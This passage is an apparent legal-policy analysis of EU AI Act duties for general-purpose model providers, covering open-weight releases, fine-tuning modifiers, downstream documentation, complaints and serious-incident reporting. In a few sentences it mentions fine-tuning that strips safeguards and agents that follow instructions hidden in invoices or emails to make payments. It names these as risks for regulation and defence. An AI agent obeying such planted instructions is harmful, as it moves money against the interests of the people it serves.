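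Once the weights are public, the provider can stop offering them, publish a safer version or warn people about altered copies, but it can't change the copies already in circulation, so the important decisions come before release. The Code suggests withholding the weights at first, giving access to vetted users and widening it as evidence comes in. The Model Report must also compare the model's systemic risks with safeguards in place to those of the "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose full abilities testers have drawn out. The estimate with safeguards may be realistic for a hosted model, but for downloadable weights the provider should rely much more on the fully elicited estimate. If a provider puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year with safeguards and 2% without, and has set itself a limit of 1%, it could offer the model on its own servers but not publish the weights.

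Safety terms in a licence only influence people who respect licences, but they are easy for the provider to add. Less advanced models can lose the open-source exemption if their licence contains the wrong restriction. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a licence that allows only research use does not qualify, but proportionate terms against uses that would pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights are acceptable. Models with systemic risk cannot benefit from the exemption, so their providers lose nothing under the Act by adding stricter terms.

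A provider may also argue that its release adds little danger because an equally capable model is already available for download. The Code applies similar reasoning to theft, and exempts from its security commitment any model that is less capable than one with public weights. It is stricter about misuse. A signatory can shorten its assessment by comparing its model with a "safe reference model", but not if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's own risks are unacceptable. A provider therefore cannot use a competitor's dangerous model to shorten its assessment, though it may still mention that model when it estimates how much harm its own release would add.

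It is unclear how long the provider's duty lasts. Under the Code's glossary, monitoring continues until the provider or others retire the model from the market. If the provider removes its download page while hundreds of copies remain on other websites, it is arguable whether the model is still available on the market. Under the Guidelines, the provider is the company that uploads its model, not the third-party repository that hosts it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, points out that platforms hosting large numbers of models have become influential intermediaries, which fit poorly into the largely linear value chain the Act presumes. A provider that wants an altered copy of its model taken down can only ask the hosting platform, which has the power to remove it.

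### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission's Guidelines usually do not make the person who removed the safeguards responsible for the altered model. In principle, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". An indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model.

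If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a modifier that fine-tunes it with 10^22 reaches only a thousandth of the threshold, even if the fine-tuning removes every safeguard. At six operations per parameter for each unit of text, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 1,000 units each would take 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

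The criterion thus measures the size of the modification rather than its effect on the model. The Commission justifies this on the grounds that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification on this scale will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and should include them in its own assessment. The Guidelines do not state that rule, but it fits the Code's requirement to withstand fine-tuning attacks. Because the criterion is "indicative", the Commission also has some room to treat a small but dangerous modification as a significant change in systemic risk.

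*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers companies that modify models, in the context of risks ranging from intimate image abuse to bioterrorism. A test based on computation alone cannot distinguish a modification that makes such abuse easier from one that improves a model's Portuguese. CERRE expects computation to become a poorer proxy for risk as fine-tuning and distillation improve. *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test in which computation is only one element. That would be closer to the Commission's principle but harder to apply. A small company can calculate in an afternoon how much computation it used, but it may need weeks of expert testing to find out whether it has made a model more dangerous.

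If a modifier does not know how much computation the original systemic-risk model took and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model in the example. The company is well below its threshold of 10^25 if it knows the original figure, but if it can't even estimate that figure, it exceeds the substitute threshold and becomes a provider. The original provider can prevent this by disclosing how much computation it used.

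It is sometimes unclear who has modified a model. Many companies fine-tune a model by uploading examples to its provider's service, without receiving the weights. The Guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment but suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. An original provider that keeps the weights may therefore be treated as having modified its own model, and it could then hardly claim that it did not foresee the change.

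Legal sources differ on the duties of a modifier above the threshold when the original model has systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, finds that it is not always clear whether the burden falls on the original provider, the modifier or both. Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification, but paragraph 68 of the European Commission's Guidelines applies that limit only to the duties in Article 53, such as documentation. Under paragraphs 70 and 71, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with the obligations for systemic-risk models. The modifier may therefore document only its own changes, but it has the full duties of Article 55 for the resulting model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold,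 though more may do so as companies spend more on them.

### Models kept off the Union market

A company can also become a model's provider without modifying it. Suppose an American company supplies its model only to customers outside the Union, and a Canadian customer builds it into a translation app that it sells in Spain. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, the model is then on the Union market and the American company is its provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer. But if the American company has excluded the model's distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its integration into systems intended for the Union, the Canadian firm becomes the provider.

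A licence term that excludes the Union has much more legal effect than an ordinary restriction. A customer who ignores the exclusion becomes the model's provider, whereas the original provider keeps that role if a customer ignores a ban on political campaigning. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act, so someone has to be responsible for each one.

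The Canadian firm may struggle to meet that responsibility. If the model has systemic risk, the firm must evaluate it, assess its risks and protect it against theft, perhaps without access to the weights or any knowledge of the training data. In practice, the firm would need help from the American company, which excluded the Union and may not want to give it. Without that help, the firm would have to use another model or leave the Spanish market.

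The exclusion does not help a company that supplies European customers directly, because the company is then placing the model on the Union market itself. The case is harder when a company excludes the Union in its licence, learns that dozens of customers sell there anyway, and does nothing. The Guidelines require a clear exclusion but do not mention enforcing it. A court might doubt that an exclusion is unequivocal if the company knowingly profits from breaches of it.

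### Planning for uses nobody has invented

All this assumes that a provider can foresee enough to make the duty meaningful, which Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* questions. The Act's definition of risk comes from legal and actuarial traditions in which people can foresee harms and assign probabilities to them, and the article argues that general-purpose AI models complicate that approach. Carey similarly criticizes the Act for turning uncertainty about systemic risk into a legal category instead of resolving it.

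If an agent can choose from 100 tools, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. No provider can test every group with every kind of user, and new tools will keep adding combinations.

The duty to assess foreseeable uses is easier to meet if it concerns classes of use. The provider then has to predict that someone will use a persuasive model for campaigning, but not which consultancy will write to voters. Similarly, an agent that can both read messages from strangers and spend money is an obvious target for fraud, whichever email program and bank it uses, although most pairs of tools create no new danger. The duty also continues after release. A use that nobody could have expected at release becomes foreseeable once the first reports of it appear, and the provider then has to assess it.

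This reply is convincing for hosted models, because the provider can act on what it learns in March. It is much less convincing for downloadable weights, because the provider may learn of a new danger and be unable to do anything about copies already downloaded. That is a reason to require more foresight before a provider publishes weights than before it opens access to a hosted model.

The classes also have to be narrow enough to test. "Agents may take harmful actions" is true of every agent, so it doesn't help a tester decide what to test. A useful class would specify who uses the model, what access it has and how the harm could become large, for example accounting agents with payment rights that obey instructions hidden in invoices. A provider that records its assumptions in this much detail gives the AI Office more to criticise, but it also gains some protection against being judged in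 hindsight. Almost any chain of events looks foreseeable after an accident, and a dated record shows what the provider had reason to expect at the time.

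## What model providers must tell the companies that build on them

A model provider can foresee that its model will sometimes fail in other companies' products, but it cannot prevent every failure. Those companies can add their own limits and checks, but they need to know what to check for. Article 53(1)(b) of the Act therefore requires model providers to inform them.

### A list and a purpose

Article 53(1)(b) requires the model provider to draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that "intend to integrate" the model into their AI systems. A software firm still choosing between two models can therefore ask for the documentation of both.

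The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model and contain, "at a minimum", the items in Annex XII. Supplying only those items may not be enough. If it always were, the requirement of a good understanding would add nothing, and the words "at a minimum" would be hard to explain. A provider that knows its model often misreads Hungarian CVs should tell a Hungarian recruitment firm, even though the list does not mention known weaknesses.

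The list will probably matter more in practice than the purpose, because the AI Office can easily check whether a document states the number of parameters but could argue with a provider for months about what a "good understanding" requires.

### Annex XI and Annex XII compared

Annex XI describes a longer set of documentation for the authorities. According to the European Commission, the AI Office can request it from the provider, including on behalf of national authorities that need it for supervision. The EU's 2026 Omnibus changed neither annex.

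| Item | Annex XI (authorities, on request) | Annex XII (downstream providers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, suitable systems, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with their maximum size |
| Technical means needed for integration | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software, relevant software versions | Not listed | Yes, where applicable |
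| Training, testing and validation data | Type, provenance, curation, quantity, main characteristics, selection, methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias | Type, provenance and curation |
| Design of the model and its training, with reasons for the main choices | Yes | No |
| Computation, training time and energy consumption | Yes | No |
| Evaluation methods and results | Only for models with systemic risk | No |
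| Adversarial testing, fine-tuning and other adaptations | Only for models with systemic risk | No |
| How the software components fit together | Only for models with systemic risk | No |

Almost everything in Annex XII is also in Annex XI. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) calls Annex XII a strict subset, but it adds details about hardware, software and input size. These details help a company connect the model to its product rather than judge how well the model works.

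The most serious omission from Annex XII is evaluation results. The provider of a model with systemic risk must document its tests for the AI Office, but the annex does not require it to show the results to a firm that will use the model to rank applicants. The firm also does not see the systemic risk assessment in the Model Report.

Some model providers voluntarily publish far more than Annex XII requires, such as the bias results in Anthropic's system cards. A downstream provider may therefore know a good deal about a leading model, but the model provider chooses which results to publish.

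### Requests under the Code

The Code's Transparency Chapter combines the two annexes into a single Model Documentation Form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers licensing, technical specifications, intended uses, integration, training methods, datasets, and energy and compute use. Signatories complete it before they place the model on the market and keep it for at least ten years. The form indicates which items are for downstream providers and which are only for authorities. It follows the annexes closely, and none of its headings covers evaluation results.

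Signatories must also publish contact details for requests. When a downstream provider asks for its part of the documentation, or for clarification, the signatory has 14 days to respond unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. The downstream provider can also request further information that it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. The recruitment firm could therefore ask whether the model provider has tested for bias against people with gaps in employment, though the model provider would initially decide whether the firm needs the answer.

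The European Commission expects model providers to make the documentation available "proactively", so a signatory to the Code that waits for requests may not satisfy the Commission's reading of the Act. Publishing the documentation, which the Code encourages, would avoid the problem. The 14-day deadline is a commitment under the Code, so it does not apply to Meta or xAI, which did not sign the Transparency Chapter, but both still have the duty in Article 53.

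### Why open weights are not enough

The exemption for free and open-source models covers both sets of documentation. The European Commission points out that open models already provide transparency, since anyone can run and examine them. But published weights do not show what data the provider used for training, and a small firm cannot find a model's weaknesses by inspecting several hundred billion weights.

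The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because, under Recital 104, openness is not a sufficient reason to release their providers from the Act's obligations. Companies that run downloaded copies of these models also need the documentation because they have to add any missing safeguards themselves.

### What the recruitment firm needs to know

Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions for recruitment tools. Their example, which is similar to the one used here, is a tool that uses another company's language model, without fine-tuning it, to extract information from CVs, compare it with the job description and score the applicants. Staff make the final decision. The checklist has not yet been tested in user studies, but it gives a good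 idea of how much evidence the software firm will need.

To check whether the tool is biased against some groups, the firm can send the model CVs from varied fictional applicants, or remove one detail from a CV and see whether the score changes. Annex XII requires the provider to tell the firm the type and origin of the training data. If most of the text was in English, the firm has reason to check how the tool handles Polish CVs. But Annex XII does not require the provider to share its own bias results or its methods for detecting bias in the data.

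The firm must also declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use. Annex XII helps a little, because the maximum input size shows whether a 20-page academic CV will fit, but it includes no accuracy figures. Even if the firm could see every result the AI Office can request, it would probably not find one for ranking nurses in Portugal, so it would have to measure the tool's accuracy at that task itself.

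Test results can also go out of date. One question on the checklist is whether the firm has identified events at its suppliers that could cause errors, such as a model update or a change in the model's answers. If the firm tests its tool in March and the provider updates the model in May, the results may no longer hold. The provider must keep the documentation current, but no item in Annex XII requires it to describe how the model's behaviour has changed. The firm can protect itself by staying on a fixed version, if the provider offers one, and repeating its tests before switching.

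An applicant may later ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the Act, and the employer will need the firm's help to give one. The firm has more ways to estimate which parts of a CV influenced the score if the model's weights are open, because with a closed model it can observe only the inputs and outputs.

A short warning from the model provider could make a firm's tests of its own CV-screening tool much more effective. Suppose 5% of applicants have a long gap in employment, and the tool leaves one in ten of them off the shortlist because of it, or one applicant in 200 overall. If the firm tests the tool on 200 ordinary applications, about one applicant will lose a place because of a gap, and nobody is likely to notice. If the provider has warned the firm about gaps, the firm can write 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap. That takes only twice as many CVs, and in about 20 of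 the pairs the tool should shortlist only the CV without the gap.

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) are less concerned about missing information. On their reading, a company that builds on a model can largely rely on the public summary of training data that Article 53 also requires, and has to document only what it controls, such as its fine-tuning data and the documents its product searches. They are right that the Act does not expect a small firm to document billions of web pages. But a summary of training data does not describe how the model behaves, and the firm is still responsible for its tool's bias and accuracy. Paul and Nandy's own compliance software goes beyond the summary by varying demographic details in otherwise identical requests and comparing the answers.

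### Agreements and cooperation under Article 25

Article 25(4) could give the recruitment firm much of what Annex XII leaves out. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The text that the European Union adopted in 2026 expressly covers anyone who supplies an "AI model". The agreement could therefore include bias results, notice of updates or access for testing.

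For recruitment tools, however, this duty applies only from 2 December 2027. A tool already on the market by then comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, so some firms may be unable to rely on Article 25(4) for years. Replacing the underlying model might well count as such a change, but the amended Act does not give that example.

A small firm will also have little influence over the terms. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but according to Punzi and colleagues it has not yet published any. As substitutes, they mention contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, drafted with the Commission's support, and sample clauses from the Society for Computers and Law. Without an accepted standard, most firms will probably sign whatever the model provider offers.

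The Omnibus added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the list of infringements that can lead to fines. This gives both companies a reason to sign an agreement, though its terms may not be generous. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A company that publishes weights may therefore need an agreement with firms it doesn't know about. A licence that promises certain documentation might be enough.

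Article 25(2) is more specific about what one company must give another, but it covers a different situation, in which a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by adapting a finished chatbot to rank applicants. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, access for testing and a description of "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly ruled out such adaptations.

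The recruitment firm in the example cannot use Article 25(2) because it builds directly on the model, not on a finished system, even if the chatbot and the model have the same weaknesses. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the amended paragraph as a partial answer to downstream companies' need for information. The paragraph helps companies that adapt finished products, but the many companies that connect their own software to a model need a good agreement under Article 25(4).

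### How missing information adds to systemic risk

A company that does not know about a fault in a model will pass it on to its customers. If the model provider in the recruitment example warned all 50 software firms about the model's fault with employment gaps and 40 corrected their tools, the number of lost places would fall from 25,000 to 5,000, assuming the firms were of equal size. A single firm correcting its own tool would prevent only 500 of those losses.

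Without a warning, a firm may see the effects of the fault but not recognise it. If applicants with gaps rarely reach the shortlist, the firm may assume that employers want this. It will then have no reason to report a problem to the model provider, which may never learn of it.

*Regulating AI Agents* describes knowledge as unevenly divided along the value chain. Model providers usually have more technical expertise, while the companies that build and use systems know more about the setting in which they are used. An accounting firm knows which payments would be unusual for its clients, but it may not know that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in an invoice. The firm needs both facts to decide when a person should approve a payment.

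Article 55 may require a model provider to disclose more than Annex XII does. If the provider relies on other companies' safeguards when it judges a systemic risk acceptable, the AI Office can reasonably ask what it has told those companies. And if a warning is the easiest effective way to reduce the risk, a provider that gives none will struggle to show that it has mitigated the risk adequately. This argument applies only to risks that meet the definition of systemic risk, and it is uncertain whether bias in recruitment does. For other weaknesses, downstream providers have to rely on Article 53 and their contracts.

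### Trade secrets, security and cost

The duty in Article 53(1)(b) does not override the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. Under EU law, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The exact mixture of data used to train a leading model easily qualifies. A finding that the model scores job applicants lower for gaps in employment might embarrass the provider, but it is a weaker candidate because it would do little to help a competitor build a better model.

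Providers can also share trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection for them. Punzi and colleagues accept that limiting disclosure to protect trade secrets may be proportionate, but warn that it leaves less evidence to prove that a system complies. The Act has no procedure for checking a claim of secrecy before the provider relies on it. A downstream provider that doubts the claim can negotiate, choose another model or complain to the Commission.

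Security is a better reason to withhold some results. A detailed report on how testers got around a model's safeguards would help attackers as well as companies trying to block them. If 10,000 companies receive such a report and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it within a year, at least one leak is almost certain. Model providers should therefore assume that anything they send to all their customers will become public. They can still tell customers what to protect without explaining how the attack works, for instance by advising them not to let an agent make payments based on an email.

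The work of disclosure is less of an obstacle than it seems, because withholding information also creates work for the companies that build on the model. Suppose each of the 50 recruitment firms wants to test 40 features of a CV, with 200 pairs of CVs for each feature. That makes 16,000 CVs per firm and 800,000 in total. The model provider could run the basic tests once and publish the results. Each firm would still have to test its own instructions and settings, but it could concentrate on the features that had caused problems in the provider's tests.

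Even full disclosure has limits. Paul and Nandy give the example of a chatbot whose rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9% after its operator updates the documents it searches. The model has not changed, so its provider could not have warned the operator. Disclosure can also become a way to shift responsibility. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software companies in the United States passed the management of risks on to their users. A model provider could do the same with a 300-page list of every conceivable weakness, which few customers would read and would mainly protect the provider.

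The case for fuller disclosure is therefore strongest for bias results, accuracy in different languages and known failures in common uses. This information is useful to many companies and gives attackers and competitors little help. Adding it to Annex XII would help the recruitment firm more than giving the firm everything listed in Annex XI, most of which concerns how the provider built the model.

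### Complaints to the Commission

A downstream provider that does not get the information it is entitled to can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2). The complaint must be reasoned and give the model provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the provisions concerned (article text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*). The Commission published a form and an email address for these complaints on 31 July 2026, two days before it gained the power to fine model providers.

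According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the complaint may concern any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The recruitment firm could therefore complain about missing documentation or about a failure to assess systemic risk. It must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give the Commission enough information to assess the alleged breach. Providing that information is fairly easy if the model provider ignored a request for documentation, but much harder if the firm suspects a poor risk assessment, because it cannot see the assessment.

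The firm must also give its name. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026), an article in the marketing trade press, notes that the company complained about can get access to the file to defend itself. The Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the file. A small firm may hesitate to accuse a supplier it cannot easily replace. Its employees could instead use the AI Office's anonymous whistleblower tool if they count as professionally connected to the model provider, which is doubtful for a customer's staff.

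No complaint through the new channel appears to be public yet. Successful complaints may take a long time, because neither Article 89(2) nor the Commission's page sets a deadline for a decision. But when a national authority asks the AI Office to examine an AI system the Office supervises, the amended Act gives the Office four months to say whether it will act.

This channel is only for downstream providers, not employers or applicants. Any person or company can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. An applicant who suspects that a recruitment tool is biased can complain to a national authority about the tool, but the firm that made it holds the formal right to complain about the documentation behind it.

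## What model providers can learn about downstream use and harm

To assess risk at Union level, a model provider needs to know what other companies use its model for, how many people their products affect and what has gone wrong. If each of 10,000 companies sees a rare error once in 17 years, only someone who hears from many of them can recognise the fault. The Act contains several duties to report harm, but most of the reports do not go to the model provider.

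### Who has to report to whom

| Who reports | What | To whom | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Risks and serious incidents | The system's provider and the national authority | Article 26(5) |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Data on the system's performance | Nobody (it collects and analyses the data itself) | Article 72 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incidents | The national authority | Article 73 |
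| National authority | Serious incidents | The Commission | Article 73(11) |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Article 55(1)(c) |
| Downstream provider | Use of the model and harm from it | The model provider | No duty |

Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting* summarises Article 26(5) as requiring a deployer, such as the employer in the recruitment example, to notify the system's provider immediately if the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the software firm that provides the system must in turn notify the national market surveillance authority of serious incidents. This authority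 checks products already on sale.

The Act does not require the software firm to tell the model provider how it uses the model or what harm it has seen. The employer reports to the firm and the authority, and the firm reports to the authority. The agreements under Article 25(4) cover what the model provider must supply to the firm, though the two companies can add a clause on reporting back. A model provider is entitled to a deployer's report only if it also provides the system, for instance because it sells its own recruitment tool.

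The duties on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and even then they will not cover most ordinary chatbots. If a furniture shop's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice about a gas heater, the Act requires neither the shop nor the firm that built the chatbot to report the incident to anyone.

The model provider must already "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but nobody is required to tell the provider about them. It has little foreign experience to draw on, because only the EU and China had incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

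### What the Code offers instead

The Code of Practice cannot close this gap by itself, because it applies only to the model providers that sign it. Under the Code, those providers can commit to looking for information and making it easy for others to share it.

Under Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's Code, signatories monitor their models' capabilities, behaviour and effects after release. The measure lists eleven example methods. Some depend on other people providing information, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and regular conversations with those affected. Without anyone's cooperation, a provider can also search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use its model, or analyse its own logs in ways that protect privacy.

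A signatory to the Code that offers or uses AI systems containing its own model must monitor the model in those systems. The Code has no equivalent rule for other companies' systems that contain the model. A signatory could therefore monitor its own chatbot closely, rely on an incident form for everything else and argue that its monitoring is "appropriate".

Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already found safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Independent evaluators can help find weaknesses that the provider has missed, but they can't see how a customer, such as a bank in Vienna, uses the model.

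Under Measure 9.1, signatories review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also tell downstream providers, users and others about direct channels, "if available", for reporting serious incidents to the signatory or the authorities. The software firm in the recruitment example would learn where to send a report, but it could decide not to send one.

A downstream firm might have good reasons not to report an incident to the model provider. A report could expose the firm to claims from its customers, and it would reveal something about the firm's business to a company that may sell a competing product. Recital (e) of the Code suggests agreements to share information relevant to systemic risk, with proportionate protection for sensitive information. Large model providers could write this into their standard terms. Adding a clause that required customers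 to report serious incidents within five days would take very little effort. Enforcing it would be harder, because the provider would first have to find out about unreported incidents.

Under Measure 10.1 of the Code, Signatories keep a detailed description of how companies integrate the model into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". The AI Office can request this description. A provider that knows nothing about its customers' products can submit a very short one, but the AI Office could fairly take that as a sign of poor monitoring under Measure 3.5.

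### What each sales channel reveals

How much a provider can observe depends mainly on how it supplies the model. It sees most in its own app, where it has the conversation, the user's earlier conversations if it keeps them, and any complaints, and can ask users follow-up questions. Even there, it rarely learns what happened afterwards. If someone asks about a medicine and then closes the app, the provider does not know whether they took it.

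Other companies use a programming interface, or API, to send requests to a model on the provider's servers. If its contract and the law allow, the provider can see the text of each request, the answer, the customer's account and the volume of traffic. In the recruitment example, it could see a CV and the model's score, but not how the software firm combined that score with others or whether the employer invited the applicant to an interview.

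A provider may also have deleted the relevant logs before anyone notices a problem. If it deletes API logs after 30 days and an employer notices in June that its March shortlists look odd, the requests are gone and the provider can only try to recreate them. According to Recital (j) of the European Commission's Code, information leading up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider hears of it, so signatories need a way to record it beforehand. Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep the information gathered for incident reporting for at least five years. The measure does not require them to keep every customer's requests for that long, and many business customers would object if they did.

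A provider may also sell its model through a cloud company, which runs the model in its own data centres and bills the customers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) describes cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as indispensable to nearly all AI products. If the cloud company does not share the customers' requests, the model provider may learn only their total volume and its own share of the revenue. The provider could negotiate for more, such as monthly figures by industry, but the Act does not require the cloud company to supply them.

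A provider learns least about downstream use when others download the model's weights and run them on their own machines. It can count downloads from its own page, but one download may serve a student's project or a hospital group with 40 sites. Beyond that, it relies on public information, such as a company's announcement, a modified copy in a repository or a complaint in a forum.

A provider that extrapolates from the uses it can see may get the total badly wrong. Suppose that of the 50 recruitment firms, 20 use the API, 20 buy through a cloud company and 10 run downloaded copies. If the firms are of equal size, the API customers account for 10,000 of the 25,000 lost places. A provider that managed to identify those 10,000 could multiply by 2.5 and get the right total, but only because the firms in this example all use the model in the same way. In reality, banks and hospitals probably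 have more reason than furniture shops to keep their data away from the provider, in which case the visible uses would include too few of the ones where a mistake does serious harm.

Confidentiality and data protection also limit what a provider should do with the requests it can see. To find the places applicants lost because of gaps in employment, a provider might want to remove the gaps from their CVs and run them through the model again. But the applicants gave their CVs to an employer and did not expect a model developer to experiment on them. Article 2(7) of the Act, in AGORA's copy, leaves EU data protection law in force, so the duty to monitor does not let a provider use personal data however it likes. Banks and clinics also owe their customers and patients confidentiality. A provider could learn a good deal about its model's reach from a monthly count of CV-scoring requests, without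 names or text, and this would raise far fewer problems.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

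Article 55 requires model providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's Code does, with deadlines for an initial report that depend on the harm:

- **Two days:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days:** a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights.
- **Ten days:** a death.
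- **15 days:** serious harm to physical or mental health, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the signatory's response. It can also recommend steps to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory updates its report at least every four weeks, adding an analysis of the root cause when it has one. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with any related systemic risk. The signatory will usually be the first to judge whether its measures are sufficient, so it has some influence over when the 60 days begin.

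The deadlines run from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. Suppose a patient dies on 1 March because of an error in a hospital's software, and the software firm does not tell the model's provider that the model was involved until 20 May. The provider then has until 30 May to report, almost three months after the death. This gives providers an incentive to hear less from their customers, because they then have fewer deadlines to meet. The duty to "keep track of" incidents limits that incentive, because a provider that deliberately avoids information does not fulfil it.

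Providers of high-risk systems will have similar deadlines under Article 73: two days for the most serious categories, ten for a death and 15 for the rest, according to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for software developers. Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that providers may submit an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Companies may fear that reporting a serious incident will count against them. The Code recognises that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal notes that the Commission takes the same position in connection with its reporting template for models with systemic risk.

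### One fault at a bank, a clinic and an employer

Suppose a provider updates its model, and the new version sometimes confuses the day and the month in a date. Three software firms in three countries have built products on the model: a credit-scoring tool for banks, a scheduling tool for clinics and a recruitment tool for employers.

A bank customer paid an instalment on 5 March, recorded as 05/03. The credit-scoring tool reads this as 3 May, treats the payment as two months late and recommends refusing a loan. At the clinic, a patient had an injection on 7 October, written 07/10, and needs the next one six months later. The scheduling tool reads the date as 10 July and books the injection for January instead of April, and the early dose puts the patient in hospital. The employer receives a CV from someone who left one job on 01/12/2025 and started another on 15/12/2025. The recruitment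 tool reads the first date as 12 January, finds a gap of eleven months and leaves the applicant off the shortlist.

If the duties on high-risk systems already applied, the reports would probably look like this:

| | What people notice | Report under the Act | What the model provider hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The customer complains and a clerk corrects the date | Probably none | Nothing |
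| Clinic | A patient falls seriously ill, and staff may trace the cause to the schedule | Depends on the tool's legal status | Only what the software firm chooses to mention |
| Employer | Nothing | None | Nothing |

The bank has repaired the damage and is unlikely to regard a corrected refusal as a serious incident. If it did report the refusal, the report might go to a different authority from the other cases, because a separate body may supervise financial institutions' high-risk systems (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

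The Act may not require the clinic or the software firm to report the clinic's case, even though it seems the most obvious one to report because it involves serious harm to health. If the scheduling tool is purely administrative software, it may not be a high-risk system, and then neither has to report. If it is a medical device, Article 73(10) leaves injuries to the separate reporting system for devices. The people who run that system will be looking for unsafe devices and may have no reason to ask which language model a device contains.

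At most one of the three cases is therefore likely to reach any authority, and it may not reach the AI Office. National authorities must pass on the serious incidents they receive under Article 73, but the AI Office could not learn about a bank in Austria or an employer in Poland from a single hospital admission in Portugal. The national authorities may also not be ready. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025.

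The software firms are no better placed to connect the cases. Each will look first at its own code, because the wrong date could just as well come from a scanning error or a badly designed form. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and established practices that would help companies isolate and correct failures. They also note that different sources can produce the same output, so companies cannot tell from an error alone where it came from. Responsibility is then easy to shift from one company to the next, which Hopkins and colleagues call the problem of "many hands".

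If the model provider knew where to look, it could find the fault in an afternoon by giving the old and new versions 1,000 dates each and comparing the answers. A single report with the model's name, its version and the misread date would be enough to prompt that test, and the provider could then warn the other two firms before they noticed anything. Sending the report would take little effort, but none of the three firms has a duty to do so.

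### Harm that never becomes an incident

Each error in the date example happens on a particular day, but other harm builds up so slowly that nobody can identify an incident to report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns". Yet the duty to report depends on someone recognising an incident, and a pattern may consist entirely of cases that look normal.

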